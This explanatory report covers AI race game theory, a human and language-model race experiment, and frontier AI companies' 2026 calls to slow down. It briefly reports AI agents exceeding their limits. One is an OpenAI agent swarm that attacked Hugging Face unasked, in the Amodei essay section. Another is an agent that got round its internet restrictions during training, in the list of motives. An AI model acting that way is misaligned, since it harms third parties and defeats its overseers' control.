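Fudenberg and Koh, Tan and the other modellers work out what players should do, given assumed payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They had pairs of volunteers run rival technology companies, each choosing in every round between a slower Safe move and a faster, riskier Unsafe one. Players could pull ahead of their rival, which ordinary prisoner's dilemma experiments don't allow, and could gain speed by being careless, which Zizzo's patent race didn't allow.

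### Rules and stakes

A Safe move advanced a company one step and an Unsafe move advanced it one and a half. Players also earned a small amount each round in experimental currency units (ECUs). The table gives the player's own payoff first.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company with more steps then won 100 ECUs, and tied companies got 50 each.

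The winner risked a "setback" that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk. A company that lost the race faced no such risk and kept what it had earned in the rounds.

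Within a single round, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn twice as much as two who both choose Safe. A single round is therefore what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. The only reason to choose Safe is the risk of a setback at the end of the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and 340 finished. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, made by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant received £2 and a bonus of up to £5, with 100 ECUs worth £2. To measure their general appetite for risk, participants also picked one of six coin-flip gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 ECUs to an even chance of 2 or 70.

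### Which game each group was playing

The race is easiest to analyse for players who make the same move in every round. Two Safe players share the prize and earn 1 in each of nine rounds, so each expects 50 + 9 = 59. Two Unsafe players also share the prize but earn 2 a round, and each keeps the total with probability 1 − p, where p is the maximum risk, so each expects 68(1 − p). A lone Unsafe player wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 a round, and so expects (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p). The Safe rival earns 0.6 a round and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

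| A player's expected payoff, in ECUs | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the dominant strategy, so racing is the only equilibrium. It does the two players no harm, because they earn slightly more when both race than when both hold back. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best to copy the other, and both prefer mutual safety, so the game is a stag hunt.

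Mutual safety gives both players a higher payoff than mutual racing once p exceeds 1 − 59/68, about 13 per cent. Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once p reaches 1 − 59/121.6, about 51 per cent, and mutual racing stops being one above 1 − 5.4/68, about 92 per cent. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is dominant but leaves both players worse off, only between about 13 and 51 per cent. None of the three groups played in that range.

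Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a comparison between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. For players who never change their move, both groups had the same two equilibria, so the theory does not require play to differ.

At 60 per cent, Safe is the better choice only for a player who is at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will also be Safe, whereas at 90 per cent, being 3 per cent sure is enough. This kind of difference in how much trust safety requires mattered in Dal Bó and Fréchette's repeated games.

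Real participants could also change their moves during the race, which alters the equilibria. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move in the first round wins by half a step. In a nine-round race at 90 per cent, that move carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent and raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99. So two players who always play Safe are not in equilibrium in any of the groups.

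At 90 per cent, a player facing a rival who is always Unsafe can also do better by starting Safe and then copying the rival's last move. The copier stays half a step behind, so it never wins and faces no risk, and it earns 16.6 on average. Playing Unsafe from the start would earn 6.8. At 60 per cent, playing Unsafe from the start earns 27.2, so racing is still the better reply. With these copying strategies included, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that racing is the only equilibrium at 10 and 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and copy each other, which keeps both Safe throughout. On this analysis, the registered comparison did cross the boundary between the two equilibria, and Unsafe play should have fallen sharply.

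### The two registered hypotheses

Contrary to the first registered hypothesis, people did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They chose Unsafe in 56.4 per cent of decisions at the higher risk and 55.8 per cent at the lower, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, but the theory had predicted a far larger one.

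The second hypothesis was that people with more appetite for risk, as measured by the gambles, would choose Unsafe more often. The data did not support this either. The estimated effect was close to zero and, if anything, in the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing that many people began with an Unsafe move and then reacted to their rival, which their original model had not predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant and in the direction the equilibrium analysis predicts. However, the 10 per cent group played in November 2024 and July 2025, after the others had finished, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent in the group with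 a maximum risk of 90 per cent. The differences between the groups are no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and partners' influence on each other.

### What people seemed to respond to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the same data. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a registered test, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that look significant by chance.

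Their regressions predict each choice from the previous round, the state of the race and the player's first move. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.607, or about 1.8. The last column shows how each coefficient would affect a player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing Unsafe. All the figures come from the fullest version of the regression.

| | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of Unsafe, from 50% |
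|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| Player chose Unsafe in round 1 | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 | 55% |
| Maximum risk 60% instead of 10% | −0.132 | not significant | 47% |
| Maximum risk 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 | not significant | 45% |

The rival's last move has the strongest association with a player's next choice. People who had just seen an Unsafe move tended to reply with one, much as players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas tend to return a defection. The association is significant in all four of the main regressions that include it, but it is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Some pairs may have drifted into Unsafe play together for reasons other than imitation.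 The clearest predictor in the preregistered version was the player's own last move. When the rival had just chosen Safe, people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to repeat it.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies to pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe, and it is no longer statistically significant if the regression leaves out the first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, adding the regression's other terms reverses the sign. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, for example, the terms add up to about +0.2, so a bigger lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. Each Unsafe move also puts a player further ahead, which makes it hard to tell the effect of a lead from the effect of the habits that produced it. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did.

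People who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later, but the association is only marginally significant once the regression includes the previous round.

Together, these factors explain little of what people did. McFadden's pseudo R², a standard measure of fit, rises from 0.006 to 0.040 when the regression includes the history of the race and the first move, whereas values of 0.2 to 0.4 count as excellent. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the coefficients are associations. Each player's choice depends on everything both players have done so far, so the regression cannot isolate the effect of a single move.

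### A population of four strategies

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which a population of imaginary players gradually adopts the strategies that earn more. The model has four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

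From time to time, a player who earns f₁ compares notes with one who earns f₂ and switches to the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs guide the choice. At zero the choice is random, with even odds, and at high values the player almost always copies whoever earns more. Players also switch at random at a rate μ.

With β at 2, Always Unsafe spreads when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60, and Conditionally Safe when it is 90. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, reports that these strategies produce Unsafe moves 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent of the time. People chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time, so this version of the model predicts their behaviour badly, especially at the highest risk.

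The version that fits best has μ at 0.05 and β at only 0.01, so a player has a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earns 50 ECUs more, compared with 50 per cent for someone who earns the same. This version matches the general shape of the data, with the most Unsafe play at 10 per cent and little difference between 60 and 90 per cent.

The match is weak evidence that people use these four strategies. If all four were equally common, half of all moves would be Unsafe, because swapping Safe and Unsafe leaves the set of strategies unchanged. A model with so much randomness therefore starts close to the observed figures whatever the payoffs. Its settings were also chosen using the data it is supposed to explain. The match does show that people responded to the payoffs much more weakly than an equilibrium analysis assumes.

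### Small stakes and a private risk

Low stakes may be part of the reason. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe expect £1.18 each, and two who always choose Unsafe expect about 14p each. The difference is proportionally large, but participants may not have thought hard about £1. They also played one short race against a stranger they could not talk to, while AI companies face regulators, customers and rivals they will meet again.

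The risk in the experiment is also private. A setback takes the winner's earnings and leaves the rival's alone, whereas in the models of AI races a disaster hits every racer. Holding back is therefore safer in the laboratory than in those models. Suppose one draw decided the setback and it wiped out both players' earnings. A Safe player facing an Unsafe rival would then expect 5.4(1 − p) instead of 5.4, while mutual racing would still give each player 68(1 − p). The factor (1 − p) would cancel when comparing the two, as the risk of disaster does in Tan's argument. Racing would be the best response to racing at any risk below 100 per cent, so the 92 per cent threshold would disappear. Staying half a step behind would also no longer protect a player from the setback.

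Because nobody outside the pair could lose anything, the experiment cannot show whether people would hold back to protect others, or how much danger they would impose on the public to win. Fernández Domingos and Han list the private risk and the short, simplified race among the study's limits, and suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in later versions.

### Language models in the same race

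In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published a version of the race in which language models made the choices. They compared 340 of the human participants with seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself, and neither copy saw the other's move before choosing its own.

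Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for the Gemini models. The next table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. Each model's figure comes from only ten races, and the human figures leave out the first round.

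| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, whereas people did not between 60 and 90 per cent. Neither OpenAI model showed a clear response to the level of risk. GPT-5-nano hardly raced even at 10 per cent, where racing is the only equilibrium and gives both players a slightly higher payoff.

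Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 per cent is consistent with it also choosing Safe at 60 per cent risk. If each player must repeat the same move throughout the game, this pattern gives both players their best equilibrium at every risk level. No human group came close to it.

The models played differently from people, even when their averages were similar. Pham and colleagues grouped all the races by similarity in their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano played 95 per cent of its races in three mostly Safe patterns and Claude Opus 5 played all of its races in two. GPT-5.4-nano had the average closest to people's, but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

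The models also differed in what they responded to. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. For people, the rival's previous move supplied 48 per cent of the predictive weight, which agrees with the earlier regressions. But the program predicted people's choices only slightly better than guessing, so this is 48 per cent of a small amount of predictive power. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's previous move supplied 51 per cent. For GPT-5-nano the largest factor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

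People and models differ most sharply in how appetite for risk relates to play. People's choices in the gambles had almost no connection with how they played. When Pham and colleagues told a model its company executive's attitude to risk, moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The description works as an instruction rather than revealing a preference the model already had.

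### Races with more players

Pham and colleagues also ran races of three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe much more often than in its two-player games, where it averaged about 55 per cent.

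A larger group changes the game because more players share the round payments and the prize. If players stick to one move throughout, mutual safety between two players is an equilibrium once the maximum risk reaches 51 per cent. Under the payoff rule for larger groups, the threshold is 69 per cent with three players, 78 with four and 83 with five. The threshold rises because a lone Unsafe player still takes the whole prize, while each Safe player's share shrinks as the group grows. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, adding a third player therefore turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

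This does not explain GPT-5.4-nano's behaviour. Its Unsafe play was more than 20 points higher in the larger groups at all three risk levels, including 10 per cent, where racing was already the only equilibrium. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing the increase to the number of players, because they did not run a matching two-player version and the larger games also had longer prompts.

Being behind had no consistent effect either. When the prompt did not describe its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time and those in last place 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably arises because players who often choose Unsafe end up in front, a problem that also affects the human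 data.

### Did the models understand the race?

Pham and colleagues doubt that a sensible-looking move shows that a model understands the game. They gave a quiz of 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and read the payoff for a single round without error. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models may have done better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

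The way the game was described also affected the choices made. When Pham and colleagues presented the same rules to the Qwen model as a technology race, it never chose Unsafe at any risk level. Under other stories with identical payoffs, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity in *GT-HARMBENCH*, which gave 15 models 1,535 one-off scenarios. In one scenario, two companies must choose between finishing safety work on an AI system and rushing its release. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the category in which the researchers place capability races, two copies of the same model cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about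 91 per cent of the time.

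## The AI companies and the call to slow down in 2026

The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose between speed and safety for a bonus of a few pounds. In 2026 the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, faced a similar choice with far more at stake. Several of their leaders asked for rules that would slow all of them down, arguing that any company that slowed down alone would be at too great a disadvantage. The companies' statements and actions that year provide a partial test of that argument.

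### From a pledge to pause to a call for a speed limit

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule resembles the frontrunner's behaviour in Roussel's model, where only a state with a clear lead will pause regardless of what its rival does. If every company adopted this rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause.

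On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The article relayed a report by Axios and described the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's offer to pause depended on every rival doing the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

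In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter states that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but does not ask for a slowdown itself.

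On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on making AI systems behave as people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

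He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

His main rivals replied within days. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. xAI founder Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his suggestion that competitors examine one another's models before release. Google DeepMind chairman Demis Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

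On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and the progress of safeguards. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had already taken two steps on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first big stage of building a model, for its next generation of models by at least six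 weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, and they want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Without shared standards, they wrote, the more cautious companies fall behind.

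### What a prisoner's dilemma would require

This is a prisoner's dilemma only if each company ranks the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst: it races while its rivals hold back, everyone holds back, everyone races, and it holds back alone.

| Game | Would the company race if its rivals held back? | Would it race if they raced? | Does it prefer joint restraint to a joint race? |
|---|---|---|---|
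| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restraint is dominant | No | No | Yes |

The 2026 statements bear most directly on the last column. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported some form of common restraint, which counts against Deadlock. But public support is easy to give, and some companies may want restraint more than others. If everyone slowed down at once, a company a few months behind would lose its chance to catch up, while the leader would keep its place. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning when he made his proposal.

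The proposed restraint is also mild. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A company could therefore prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but still prefer a race to a joint halt. It would then face a prisoner's dilemma over the slowdown and Deadlock over the halt.

Whether a company would race if its rivals held back is harder to establish, because the rivals have never all held back. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. If they mean it, and if they think a lone winner would risk losing that control, OpenAI is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it were confident that its rivals would too. The research scientist John Schulman seems to have been thinking along similar lines when he signed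 the July letter. He hoped it would "help establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows of the need, knows that the others know, and so on. Like a credible promise, it can help players in a stag hunt but not in a single prisoner's dilemma.

The companies most often make the claim in the middle column, that a company has to race if its rivals are racing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the precedent of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. People later died as a result. But the AI companies' own decisions do not fit the claim well.

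### Companies that slowed down alone

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic then postponed its next training run. These decisions would not be expected if racing as fast as possible were always the best reply to a racing rival.

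The companies reported that holding back put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wrote of "a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also called six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, Tech Trenches reports.

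Nobody has published a figure for these costs, and a company that wants credit for its caution has a reason to stress them. Anthropic's share price did not clearly reflect them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose roughly 7 per cent at the opening after the company announced the delay. That is weak evidence that investors welcomed caution, because the shares were due to join a major index that day and funds that track the index had to buy them.

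Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google credited self-improvement for part of Gemini's progress. Anthropic also kept selling new products. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and two further models on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic delayed a model that customers would not have seen for some time, and the general release of some newer ones.

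The companies also had reasons of their own for going slower, which a table with only speed and market share in it would miss:

- Security. Anthropic said it would use the delay to protect its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A thief who copied them would get the model without paying for the training.
- Accidents. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced OpenAI's pause to an agent that got round its internet restrictions during training. An agent like that can harm its own maker first.
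- Reputation. Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then take more interest in the practice. He calls the process a race to the top.
- Regulation. A company that already follows a rule loses less than its rivals when the rule becomes law, and it has more influence over how legislators write it.

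These motives might lead a company to slow down a little by itself, but not necessarily enough. Suppose two companies each decide how many weeks to delay their next model. In this invented example, a delay of d weeks is worth 6d − d²/2 to the company that makes it, after subtracting lost sales from the gains in security and reputation. Each week that its rival waits is worth another 4, because the rival competes less and is less likely to cause a disaster. Each company then does best to wait six weeks whatever the other does, earning 18 from its own delay, compared with 0 if it does not wait. Now suppose both could wait ten weeks instead. The table gives company A's payoff first.

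| | B waits 6 weeks | B waits 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits 6 weeks | 42, 42 | 58, 34 |
| A waits 10 weeks | 34, 58 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both companies slow down voluntarily. Their combined payoff is highest when each waits ten weeks. If every week of delay also prevented harm worth 5 to people outside the companies, the best outcome for society would be fifteen weeks each. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone, but it is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma over any longer delay. The second possibility is the one that matters for policy, and the public record does not settle it because no company has said how much longer it would have waited if its rivals had waited too.

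### Would China slow down?

Even if the American companies could restrain one another, they would still have foreign competitors. In September, President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China, although he left room for safety limits, according to the Globes article *האזהרות מפני ה־AI מציפות את השאלה*. He has also used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, on the Greek technology news site InfoCom (2026).

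The argument assumes that Chinese developers would not want to slow down and that they could keep up their pace without American developers ahead of them. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk examined the second assumption and largely rejected it.

The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, measured by public release dates. ChinaTalk would add two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for longer. The gap is not wider partly because Chinese companies benefit from following, and ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. They train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, adopt methods that others have already proved, and sometimes steal secrets. They can also buy training material more cheaply a few months after American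 companies do.

ChinaTalk relies mainly on the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to estimate how much following helps. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving roughly the gap that Epoch measured.

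The difference matters to a country thinking of slowing down alone. If Chinese developers kept their full speed, a single six-week delay would shorten a seven-month American lead to five and a half months. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new generation of models, if it added its whole length to the schedule, would erase the lead by the third or fourth generation. If Chinese developers depend on following American ones, these figures overstate the loss, because a slower American frontier gives them less to copy. In ChinaTalk's example, following is worth six months of progress, and American companies hold their models back six months longer than before. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

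A limit on computing power would reduce America's lead more, but ChinaTalk does not expect it to erase the lead, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead and each doubling adds the same amount, each adds just over three months. American companies could then halve their computing power and lose about a quarter of that lead.

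Most of the models of AI races described earlier assume that neither side's speed depends on the other's. If the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, a leader that slows down also slows the follower, so slowing down alone achieves more than those models predict. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

The evidence only loosely supports that conclusion. Little is known about how much distillation achieves, and the institute's estimate relies on a few cases, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Chinese companies are also closest to American ones in how well their AI agents write software, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement and for cyberattacks. Later release dates also do not reduce any danger that arises inside the companies, and ChinaTalk says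 they are not a form of pacing.

Blocking distillation would lengthen America's lead over China, but each month of American restraint would then use up more of that lead, because China's speed would depend less on America's. Anthropic reports early signs that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data that others collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round this. Amodei proposes to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment and by acting against distillation, so that American companies have time to be careful.

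These estimates don't show what China's government wants. It may be willing to slow down too if it fears losing control of AI as much as the American companies say they do. Otherwise, the United States would have to rely on the length of its lead.

### What each proposal would change

The 2026 proposals would change different parts of the game, and some would have much less effect in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt.

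Embedded evaluators change what the players know. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important decisions about safety without knowing whether other companies met comparable standards. Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Evaluators could help in a stag hunt, or in a repeated game, where quick detection makes restraint easier to sustain. But they could do so only if a company's rivals learn what the evaluators find.

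OpenAI also decided to publish the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI treats it as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on 22 November for shared measures of progress like this one and for agreement on what monitoring each new threshold would require. A common scale would make a limit easier to specify. It would also show the companies exactly how close they are to one another, which can make a race either safer or more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

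Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Companies under the law could no longer gain by skipping the wait, so none would have to trust the others to observe it. Anthropic has begun a trial of its own version, with a 14-day wait.

The rule's effectiveness would depend on its definitions. Anthropic's version would exempt safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and which makes models more capable. A company could also make up for the delay by spending more on computing power or human researchers, much as trading firms that could no longer gain from faster cables would look for another advantage. Progress would still be slower than in the race the rule is meant to prevent.

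Liability and licences change the payoffs. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety rule. A large enough penalty on every firm that races makes holding back the dominant strategy, but if courts held only half of careless firms responsible, the penalty would have to be twice as large. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest where the possible harm is greatest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, and Amodei agrees.

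He would therefore also let regulators block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. This power works like a licence, because the company cannot sell the model until it has satisfied the regulator. The penalty comes before anyone is hurt, and it is not limited by how much money the company has.

Conditional commitments change how players respond to one another. Anthropic's offer in June was one, and so in effect was its February policy, which tied a pause to its own position in the race. The condition protects a company from having to hold back alone. But if a promise takes effect only when everyone joins, one refusal can defeat it. If a company will slow down only when all five of its rivals do, and each rival is 90 per cent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all five agree is 59 per cent. If each is only 80 per cent likely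 to agree, the chance falls to 33 per cent. A promise to match whatever most rivals do would be less likely to fail, but the company would have to tolerate some rivals that keep racing.

Small promises that others can copy quickly avoid part of this problem. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI followed within hours. This is what one would expect in a race to the top, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model, so it is weak evidence that the companies would match one another on speed. Companies can also drop promises they have copied. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants a law mainly because he thinks one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

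### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Competition authorities are suspicious of any agreement among rivals to hold back output, because it can harm customers as the price cartel described earlier did. Amodei admitted in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. As in the patent race, the economic answer depends on whether the public gains more from the added safety than it loses by waiting for the products. A court would have to judge that using evidence held mostly by the companies.

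The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

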